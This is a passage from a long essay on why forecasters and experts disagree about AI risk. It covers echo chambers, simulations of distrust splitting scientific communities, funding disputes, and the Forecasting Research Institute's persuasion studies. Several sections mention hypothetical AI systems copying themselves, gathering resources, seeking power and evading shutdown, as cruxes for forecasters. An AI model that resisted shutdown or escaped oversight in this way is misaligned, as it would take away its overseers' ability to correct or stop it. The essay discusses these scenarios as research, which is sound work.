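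Nguyen adds that followers then have some reason to trust the leader more, since the prediction came true. This is too generous, because experts also deny false claims, so the prediction could have come true even if the leader was wrong. But people do make this mistake. Members of one online forum believed a pizza restaurant was hiding child slaves. A man from the forum went in with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up to the police. The forum decided he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

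Careful thinking is not enough to escape an echo chamber, because someone who grew up in one may diligently check every new source, but against beliefs that insiders supplied. Nguyen thinks such a person would have to set aside their old judgements about whom to trust and start again, but will rarely see a reason to. His hopeful example is Derek Black, whose father raised him to lead the American white nationalist movement. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust, and Black later left the movement. This is only one case, but it suggests that people may need to trust someone before they will accept that person's evidence. Something similar may be true of AI forecasters, some of whom treated their peers' opinions as a crux.

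### How distrust splits a simulated community

An echo chamber needs someone to teach distrust, but O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, found that distrust can divide a community without any teaching, even if all its members are honest, want the truth and see the same data. Their real-life example was chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors think the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment, while most think these patients have something else. Both sides want to help the patients and read the same studies, but the majority thinks it is dealing with quacks, and the minority thinks its opponents serve industry.

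O'Connor and Weatherall simulated a community of scientists who repeat the following steps:

1. Each scientist chooses between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. In fact it is better.
2. Each begins with a random probability that B is better. Scientists above 50 percent use B, and the rest use A.
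3. Each tries the chosen treatment the same number of times and reports the results to everyone. Results from A teach nobody anything, because its success rate is no secret.
4. Each updates fully on their own results but only partly on other people's. The further apart two scientists' probabilities are, the less they trust each other's reports.

The updating formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who designed it for uncertain evidence. If *H* is the claim that B is better and *E* is a result that a colleague reports, then

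$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E)\,c + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,(1-c)$$

Here *c* is the listener's confidence that the result really occurred. O'Connor and Weatherall set it with

$$c = 1 - \min(1,\, m d)\,\bigl(1 - P(E)\bigr)$$

where *d* is the distance between the two scientists' probabilities and *m* is a distrust multiplier. If the two agree exactly, *d* is 0 and *c* is 1, so the listener accepts the report in full. Now let *m* be 2 and *d* be 0.5. Their product is 1, so *c* equals *P*(*E*), the probability that the listener gave the result before hearing the report. The first formula then becomes the averaging rule, and its answer is simply the listener's old probability. Because the formula never lets *md* count for more than 1, the same happens at every distance above 0.5. Scientists more than 50 points apart therefore ignore each other completely.

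In one example, a scientist is 60 percent confident that B is better and another is 30 percent confident. The first tries B on ten patients and it works for seven. If B's true success rate is either 60 or 40 percent, this result is about five times as likely if B is better, and it raises the first scientist's confidence to 88 percent. It would raise a fully trusting colleague's confidence from 30 to 68 percent, but with a multiplier of 2 the doubtful scientist's rises only to 45. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the doubtful scientist will trust the next report less.

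A colleague who started at 20 percent would reach only 27 percent under the same formula, whereas full trust would have led to 56 percent and a decision to start using B. The two are now 61 points apart, and from here on the doubter ignores everything the believer reports and learns nothing from using A. If they are the whole community, only a run of bad results that lowers the believer's estimate could make the doubter take the believer's reports into account again.

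O'Connor and Weatherall ran a thousand simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 scientists. Without distrust, every community reached agreement, usually on the better treatment. With distrust, across all settings, about half the communities split permanently, 40 percent agreed on the truth and 10 percent agreed on the wrong answer. These shares depend on the settings, and a community with a single holdout counts as split. More distrust produced more splits and left more scientists wrong, because those who most needed the evidence ignored it. At a multiplier of 1, permanent splits were impossible, but agreement took two or three times as long.

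In another version, scientists move away from the evidence of people they strongly distrust, which usually makes matters worse. Experiments seldom find that people react this way, so the version in which they merely ignore each other is more believable.

The splits are permanent only if some people stop influencing each other altogether. If people still influence each other a little, however far apart their views are, the community eventually agrees, though this can take so long that an observer could not tell the split from a permanent one.

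### Why opinions come in bundles

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, asked why people who disagree about one subject often disagree about others that have nothing to do with it. They gave each scientist two unrelated questions and measured distance across both:

$$d = \sqrt{(p_1 - q_1)^2 + (p_2 - q_2)^2}$$

Suppose two scientists' probabilities are 40 percentage points apart on each of two questions. With a multiplier of 2, they stop listening to each other at a distance of 0.5. If only one question counted, the distance would be 0.4 and they would still listen a little. When both count, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57, so they ignore each other on both questions.

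When half of a community was already certain of one answer to an old question and half was certain of the opposite, a split over a new question tended to follow the same line. Chance determined which side took which answer. Opinions also clustered when the scientists began with random views on two or three questions. When distrust was very strong, the clustering on two questions weakened because the community broke into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

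Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the old question could also represent membership in a social group, such as a political party. If people trust evidence from their own party more, their opinions on new subjects will line up with their party's. This can happen without identity-protective cognition, because the simulated agents don't care what their group thinks of them.

The AI dispute could become tied to older political disputes. Many people who work on AI safety belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by careful reasoning how to do the most good. In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that opponents were using some members' support for open borders, and their views on gender, to discredit the movement.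 If people come to judge warnings about AI by the speaker's opinion on immigration, their forecasts about AI will start to correlate with their own opinions on immigration, although the two subjects are unrelated.

### What the simulations leave out

Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work as showing how such splits could arise. It cannot show that any real split arose that way. All the scientists in their model report honestly and without bias, so trusting everyone is always the best policy, which is not true of real communities.

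People also trust others for reasons besides shared views, such as credentials or a record of being right. *Regimes of Influence under Trust-Distrust Gating* (2026) describes simulations that treat trust and distrust as separate features of a relationship, so someone could in principle learn from a person with very different views. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor found that the desire to fit in can produce lasting splits by itself.

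The simulation also omits two things that matter for AI. Its scientists can try a treatment repeatedly and count the successes, but nobody can run ten AI transitions and count the catastrophes. Disagreement about AI risk can therefore last even among people who trust each other fully. The simulated community also has a fixed membership, while real people join the groups they already agree with.

### What AI experts know, and what they fear

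Field's survey of AI experts shows how hard it is to tell whether people learn their views from a group or join it because they already hold those views. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. About one in ten (111) replied, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

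Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Answers to two of the statements differed with familiarity as follows:

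| Safety concept | Statement | Agreed, among those who knew the concept | Agreed, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than people) | We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 15% | 41% |
| Instrumental convergence | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 29% | 41% |

People who knew about instrumental convergence were also more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer.

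Field found that beliefs about AI fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated, that people could switch a bad system off, and that companies should build advanced AI soon. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think the reverse. This clustering is less puzzling than Weatherall and O'Connor's because the beliefs support each other. For example, someone who thinks an off switch will always work has a good reason to worry less. Despite this split, 77 percent of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

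Field's interpretation that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments is plausible for some of the questions. Someone who learns why an AI system might resist being switched off has a new reason to doubt that an off switch would work. The Harvard audience's response to Soares also fits this interpretation.

The same link could arise solely because worried people choose to study the subject. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine learning researchers, 100 are worried about catastrophe. Half of the worried researchers read up on AI safety, but only a tenth of the others do. Even if the reading changes nobody's mind, 36 percent of the 140 who have read about AI safety are worried, compared with 6 percent of those who haven't.

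Field's sample contains some of this selection. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15 percent who trusted the off switch were about four people. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers, who mostly don't trust it, then roughly a quarter of the others did, which is closer to the 41 percent among people who knew less. Some sceptics may also have met the arguments early, found them weak and stopped reading, which would be less flattering to the concerned camp.

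Both readings are probably partly true, and a one-time survey cannot separate them. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning machine learning students to a term-long course on AI safety or another subject, then comparing their forecasts.

### Who joins the argument

Selection also determines whom the public hears. A 2023 post on LessWrong, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, divided the participants into "doomers", "boosters" and "realists". A commenter pointed out that people who expect AI to bring neither great benefits nor great dangers find it less important, and so say less about it. The people who say the most about AI are therefore a poor sample of informed opinion.

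AI companies select people too. Forlini reported that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they already believed AI could bring great benefits and great harm. Some safety staff who say they are frightened were therefore frightened before they joined, though listeners may assume the work frightened them.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a warning that, according to Johnston, drew 173 million views. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) objected that Coxon had belonged to an organised community of people with these fears before taking a job at Anthropic or OpenAI. Goertzel accepted that Coxon was technically capable and seemed sincere. If Goertzel is right about the history, the resignation is weaker evidence that insiders see something alarming.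 It is still some evidence, because a worried person who takes such a job and then leaves may have learned something there. The history also has no bearing on whether Coxon's arguments are sound.

The calm of other insiders should be discounted in the same way, because people who expect AI to end in disaster are less likely to take jobs building it. In Nguyen's everyday example, someone who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement then adds almost no evidence for the diet, even if each adviser reached the belief independently. A safety researcher whose colleagues all fear AI, and an engineer whose colleagues all think such fears silly, should both ask how many of those colleagues would be there if they had held a different view.

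### Accusations about money

Many people in the AI dispute suspect that the other side is paid for its opinions. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. The accusations multiplied after Coxon's resignation. Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists had used a network of charities, research groups and political committees to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online attacked METR, which evaluates AI models, partly because its chief executive had supported open borders.

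Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety groups, and traced much of this backlash to the industry and its political allies. But he found the accounts by searching for people making these attacks, so his method cannot show how much scepticism comes from the industry. Some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to the industry.

The concerned camp also makes this charge against its own members. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies to stop AI. Within three weeks of that paper's publication, another writer accused effective altruists of organising a campaign to slow AI down.

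Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. On the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by technology executives and investors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing the analysis of such spending in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), reported that an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors had supplied much of the group's money, and that the group had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.

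However, the two sides' funding overlaps. Curi described Coefficient Giving as having close ties to top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's systems. The next wave of such funding, about $40 billion a year, depends on two companies going public. Some of the people who warn about AI will therefore have more to spend if AI companies prosper.

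### When a source's interest is a fair ground for doubt

Some sources deserve distrust. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee, supposedly to study the health effects of smoking, but it selectively spread misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a simulation by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one biased participant tests only the worse option and reports inflated success. The other scientists did much better when they could give less weight to sources whose results looked improbable to them, although the biased participant still influenced some of them.

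A source's interests matter because they affect how often it would say something false. Suppose a disinterested evaluator would warn of danger 90 percent of the time if an AI system were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were safe. Another evaluator, which depends on donors who expect danger, would also warn 90 percent of the time if the system were dangerous, but 60 percent of the time if it were safe. A reader who thinks the danger 20 percent likely should raise that estimate to 69 percent after a warning from the first evaluator, but only to 27 percent after one from the second.

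If the evaluator with worried donors reports no danger, though, the reader's estimate should drop from 20 to 6 percent, because its donors did not expect that answer. Similarly, a company's admission that its model failed a safety test usually deserves more weight than its announcement that the model passed.

Readers can discount a biased warning, but it should never make them less worried unless the source would warn more often when there was no danger. People who treat a claim as false because an interested party made it behave like the distrustful scientists in the version of the model where those scientists move away from the evidence.

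Someone's interest in a conclusion is a reason to doubt their word, but much less reason to doubt a result that others can check. A computer can verify a proof regardless of who funded it. The foundation's complaint about METR fails for a related reason, since an opinion on immigration does not change the result of a test of an AI model. The foundation also objected that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. That funding would be an odd reason to expect RAND to exaggerate the danger while the administration was playing it down.

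Donors rarely need to buy opinions, because they can fund people who already hold the ones they like. A researcher can be honest and still have a job only because a donor agreed with them. It is fairer to treat such researchers as less independent than they look, as with the Paleo dieters, than to call them liars. Ten groups with the same funder count for more than one independent source but fewer than ten. Nguyen observes that conspiracy theorists underestimate independence, treating sources that really are independent as if one party controlled them all.

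Distrust is also safer when it is based on conduct rather than disagreement. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest being wary of sources whose results keep differing from most others', which would have exposed the tobacco committee without dividing honest scientists by their opinions. This works less well if most sources share the same bias. For the Lyme dispute, they propose that independent researchers review the evidence, in the hope that both sides would trust people whose views were closer to their own. In the AI dispute, evaluators such as METR could do this. They would be more likely to succeed if sceptics helped choose the tests and agreed in advance to accept the results.

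## Two experiments that asked opposed forecasters to persuade each other

Most sceptics and concerned people know each other's arguments second-hand, from posts, headlines and hostile summaries. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice put them in direct contact for weeks or months, with money on offer. Its tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its second study began in April 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. Many of the participants may have changed their views since, but the studies are still direct evidence of how long argument affects opposed views.

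### The tournament of 2022

Ordinary forecasting tournaments work because questions resolve quickly and forecasters learn how accurate they were. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that such tournaments are poorly suited to studying extinction, where feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' written reasoning. As Scott Alexander explained in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, nobody can collect a prize for predicting extinction correctly, so most of the money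 rewarded arguments that persuaded others, accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and accurate guesses of what other people would forecast.

The two groups ended far apart on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), give the medians:

| By 2100, AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
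| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

The groups disagreed less on other questions. On natural pandemics, for which there are centuries of records, the experts said 8 percent and the superforecasters 4, a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight for extinction by AI. They predicted nearly the same scores on three tests of AI ability in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found little difference in their short-run accuracy. When the researchers asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median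 for extinction by AI rose only from 0.38 to 1 percent, still well below the experts' 3. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different views of what such an AI would do, though some may come from how capable people imagined it to be.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the format. In the account Alexander quotes, he said the organisers spread the persuasion over 59 questions and asked each person to focus on at least 15. He noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue the point because he had spent so long among people who thought otherwise. Another participant, Damien Laird, thought engagement fell as the months went by.

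Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues blame the participants more than the format. They write that the result would be puzzling if people had been updating by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for confirmation, which is easier when no outcome that could embarrass them is due in their lifetime. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is what one would expect of people who mostly talk to those who agree with them, and it fits McCluskey's description of himself. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone can consistently think that AI will improve at the expected pace and then kill everyone. Bayes' rule also does not require people with different priors to agree after exchanging arguments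 that contain few new facts.

Surviving to 2100 would not settle the argument either, as Alexander pointed out. Survival has a probability of 97 percent on the experts' view and 99.6 percent on the superforecasters', so it would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his estimate of AI extinction from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent, and joked that he could go no lower because the forecasters had taught him by example not to defer. When the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most kept their earlier estimates.

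### The collaboration of 2023

The second study, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement*, tested complaints like McCluskey's. It was an adversarial collaboration with 22 people, and its main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The researchers later published it in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

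The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent and had impressed others with their reasoning. To find the 11 concerned people, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. They then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the chance above 10 percent.

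The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. A moderator ran most of these calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the experiment, and the concerned group spent 31.

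The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned person's fell from 25 to 20. With 11 people in each group, the median is one person's answer. The concerned group's median fell because of a single participant, who said that people who mattered had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. The sceptics' average fell, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, although their median rose. The concerned group's average fell from 28.4 to 23.8 percent, and more than half of that drop came from one person who went from 60 percent to 30.

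Little of this change came from persuasion. Six of the concerned people lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the public and political reaction to AI as the reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typing error. One of the sceptics who moved up, from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, had come to worry about a period in which AI systems would have growing control over people without yet being clearly superior.

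Small shifts in belief also occur outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34 percent said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and most of the rest called it complicated.

The researchers' choice of participants limits what the result can show. They picked people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already sat through months of argument in the tournament without being convinced. Superforecasters who had found the case for concern persuasive, as McCluskey had, could not join the sceptics. The sceptical side also had only two experts, so the study mostly had generalists arguing with specialists. It provides little evidence about how a debate between a sceptical AI researcher and a concerned one would go.

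The funder's role in recruiting is also a fair worry, because it already backed work on AI risk and its staff helped choose the advocates for that view. This is less of a problem for interpreting the sceptics' response, since the advocates' failure to move them is more striking if the funder chose people it thought could make the case well. But people recommended by a funder of AI safety work may be unusually committed, so its role matters more for interpreting how the advocates responded to the sceptics.

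### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The simplest was that participants had not engaged enough or had not understood the opposing case. At the end, they asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants listed the same points when asked for the sceptics' best arguments. The two groups' lists of arguments for concern also overlapped, and both included instrumental convergence.

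The sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out one claim, that *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. At least one sceptic had heard the argument on a call, but the group apparently did not think it was one of the best. Three concerned people and one sceptic said they were dissatisfied with the other group, and some on both sides thought their opponents had misunderstood them or had their facts wrong.

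Repeating an argument is also a modest test of understanding, and the researchers judged the lists themselves. They call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. Still, the sceptics spent a median of two working weeks on the study, so it is hard to believe that they only needed to hear the case properly.

### What an event by 2030 could change

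Perhaps the two groups expected different things in the next few years and would agree once those years had passed. To test this, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then gave forecasts on 33 of them in about ten minutes each and on four in about an hour each. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers used the averaging rule to work out the forecast of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

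They scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their view. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the crux. A standard measure of the distance between a new forecast *p* and an old one *q* is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and the value of information is the average distance, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

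$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(C)\,D\bigl(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\bigl(P(U \mid \text{not } C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28 percent. By the averaging rule, she must lower it to about 15.7 percent if it doesn't. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 0.0045.

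To interpret that number, the researchers compare it with the value of the best possible question, an oracle that tells Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. She expects the oracle to move her forecast to 100 percent with probability 0.2 and to zero with probability 0.8, which gives it a value of 0.217. By this measure, her crux is about 2 percent as informative as the oracle. The measure grows roughly with the square of the shift, so it makes the crux look weaker than it is. The crux would move her forecast by 5.6 percentage points on average, and the oracle would move it by 32.

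By this measure, Alice's crux was about as good as the best cruxes for the concerned group as a whole. Each participant's own best crux scored higher, with a median of about 5 percent of the maximum among concerned people and 10 percent among sceptics.

The sceptics' forecasts could not have moved far in absolute terms. It would be inconsistent for someone at 0.1 percent to see more than a 10 percent chance of ending above 1 percent, because that alone would put their expected final forecast above 0.1 percent. One sceptic, whose forecast was one in a hundred million, told a colleague that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upward. The sceptic then realized that the forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

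Several topics often argued about in public had no informational value for the median person in either group. These included whether US economic growth would average 4 percent to 2030, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would write hit apps and academic review articles.

Another of the 33 was whether AI would by 2030 be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists, would count if a panel ruled that AI had supplied the key pieces. The median sceptic thought such a solution 20 percent likely, and the median concerned person 10 percent. Neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended much on the outcome. The sceptics' was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if not, and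 the concerned group's was 20 percent if it happened and about 24 percent if not. These were ten-minute guesses, but the forecasters had to say beforehand what such a proof would mean.

The cruxes that did matter were different for the two groups, as these medians show:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
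|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
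| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

Each group was most interested in the step it was least sure of. Concerned people already assumed that a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone, so they learned little from news about weapons. They did not know whether anyone would learn to control such a system, and a solution would have lowered their risk estimate from 25 percent to 2 percent. The sceptics doubted that AI would want to harm people or be able to kill all of them, so they wanted evidence of an AI seeking power or of a weapon that could kill everyone. Solving alignment would prevent a danger they did not expect.

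### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for the event that would bring sceptics and concerned people closest together. The best was the third in the table, in which METR or a similar group finds that AI systems can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown. They illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
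|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between the two grows from 22.7 points to about 30 if the evaluators find these abilities, and shrinks to about 19 if they don't. The researchers weight these outcomes by a compromise between the two people's probabilities of such a finding, about 22 percent. The expected gap is then a little over one point, or about 5 percent, smaller than the present one.

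The averaging rule explains why the figure is so low. If Blake and Yael had agreed about how likely the event was, each person's forecast would stay the same on average, and so would the gap between them. In percentage points, an event narrows the expected gap only because people disagree about whether it will happen, and only as far as it would move their forecasts. Yael's probability for the event is about 9 points above the compromise, and Yael's forecast differs by 11 points depending on whether the event happens. The entire reduction is therefore 9% of 11, or about one point.

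A single event could close most of the gap between two forecasters only if they disagreed about that event nearly as much as they disagree about catastrophe, and agreed about almost everything that follows from it. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 40 percent. The two put the probability of explosive economic growth by 2030 at 1 and 44 percent, respectively. Both think catastrophe is 90 percent likely if that growth happens and very unlikely if it doesn't, so their disagreement would be almost entirely settled by 2030. The real participants disagreed about many steps, most of which come after 2030.

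Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but the researchers asked about each event separately. They also acknowledge that better questions may exist. Their ranking of the cruxes is unreliable, especially for the sceptics, since resampling the 11 people in that group changed most of the order.

The participants' answers were unstable. They were asked twice how their forecasts would change if two AI disasters happened within three years, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned person said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 percent. After an hour, the median was 17 percent, which would be a drop from the group's existing forecast. People also predicted their own reactions poorly. The concerned group expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, yet within weeks some had lowered theirs because governments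 were starting to act. We should therefore expect some mismatch between people's stated cruxes and how they later update, even when they have open minds.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer about what happens after 2100. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned 88 percent, that AI would outdo people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI or its misuse causes extinction, halves the population, or leaves the typical person rating their life below 4 out of 10.

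| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row is the source of the study's most quoted finding, that the concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with it. The figures are rough, since each is a separate median, and the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40 percent, not 30. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 2500, and many participants said their long-run numbers were little more than guesses.

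Still, the finding contradicts the caricature of the sceptics as unconcerned about AI risk. Several of them found their own estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The groups disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three sceptics said never. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and societies that might choose not to use the AI they had built. They gave that last possibility a 20 percent chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4 percent.

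Although the two groups agree about the next thousand years, their sharpest dispute remains, which is whether AI will deliberately cause extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast was 12 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.02 percent. They also disagree about catastrophes with many survivors, with median forecasts of 32 and 1 percent for AI killing more than 60 percent of people within five years.

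Even a dramatic change in the economy might not bring the two groups closer together. The concerned group thought it 43 percent likely that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the sceptics thought it 2 percent likely, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that powerful AI had arrived.

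### Long arguments and the burden of proof

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the world in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as theory predicts. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived.

Each side thought the other's outcome needed a long run of luck. Suppose the result depends on five independent steps, each as likely to go well as badly. The probability of extinction is about 3 percent if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, and about 97 percent if all five must go right for humanity to survive. The two estimates differ only because they assume different default outcomes.

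Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this meant. One doubted that it was a general difference in outlook, because concerned people might trust such arguments only about AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought it followed from the subject. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, so anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, which takes several steps. A third replied that this may be so, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, its supporters should lose confidence in it, particularly as it casts them as some of the most important people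 in history.

The third reader is right that a position deserves no credit for being hard to argue for. But the superforecasters earned their record on short-term questions, which were open for an average of 214 days in one large project, and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to 77-year forecasts. "It has never happened" doesn't determine a probability by itself either, because forecasters still have to choose which past events to count. Evidence can change that choice. One concerned participant had relied on the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, learned that the record was less bleak than they had thought, and lowered their estimate from 22.9 to 17.5 percent.

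### Whose change of mind would count

Among the cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were the five alignment researchers, including Soares. That crux was worth 2.43 percent of the maximum possible information value to the median concerned person and nothing to the median sceptic. For the sceptics, they were the superforecasters, and that crux was worth 1.15 percent to the median sceptic and 0.43 percent to the median concerned person.

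Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is conformity. They think people would sensibly take a trusted colleague's reversal as a sign that surprising evidence had emerged. They also conclude that the groups do not trust each other's reasoning.

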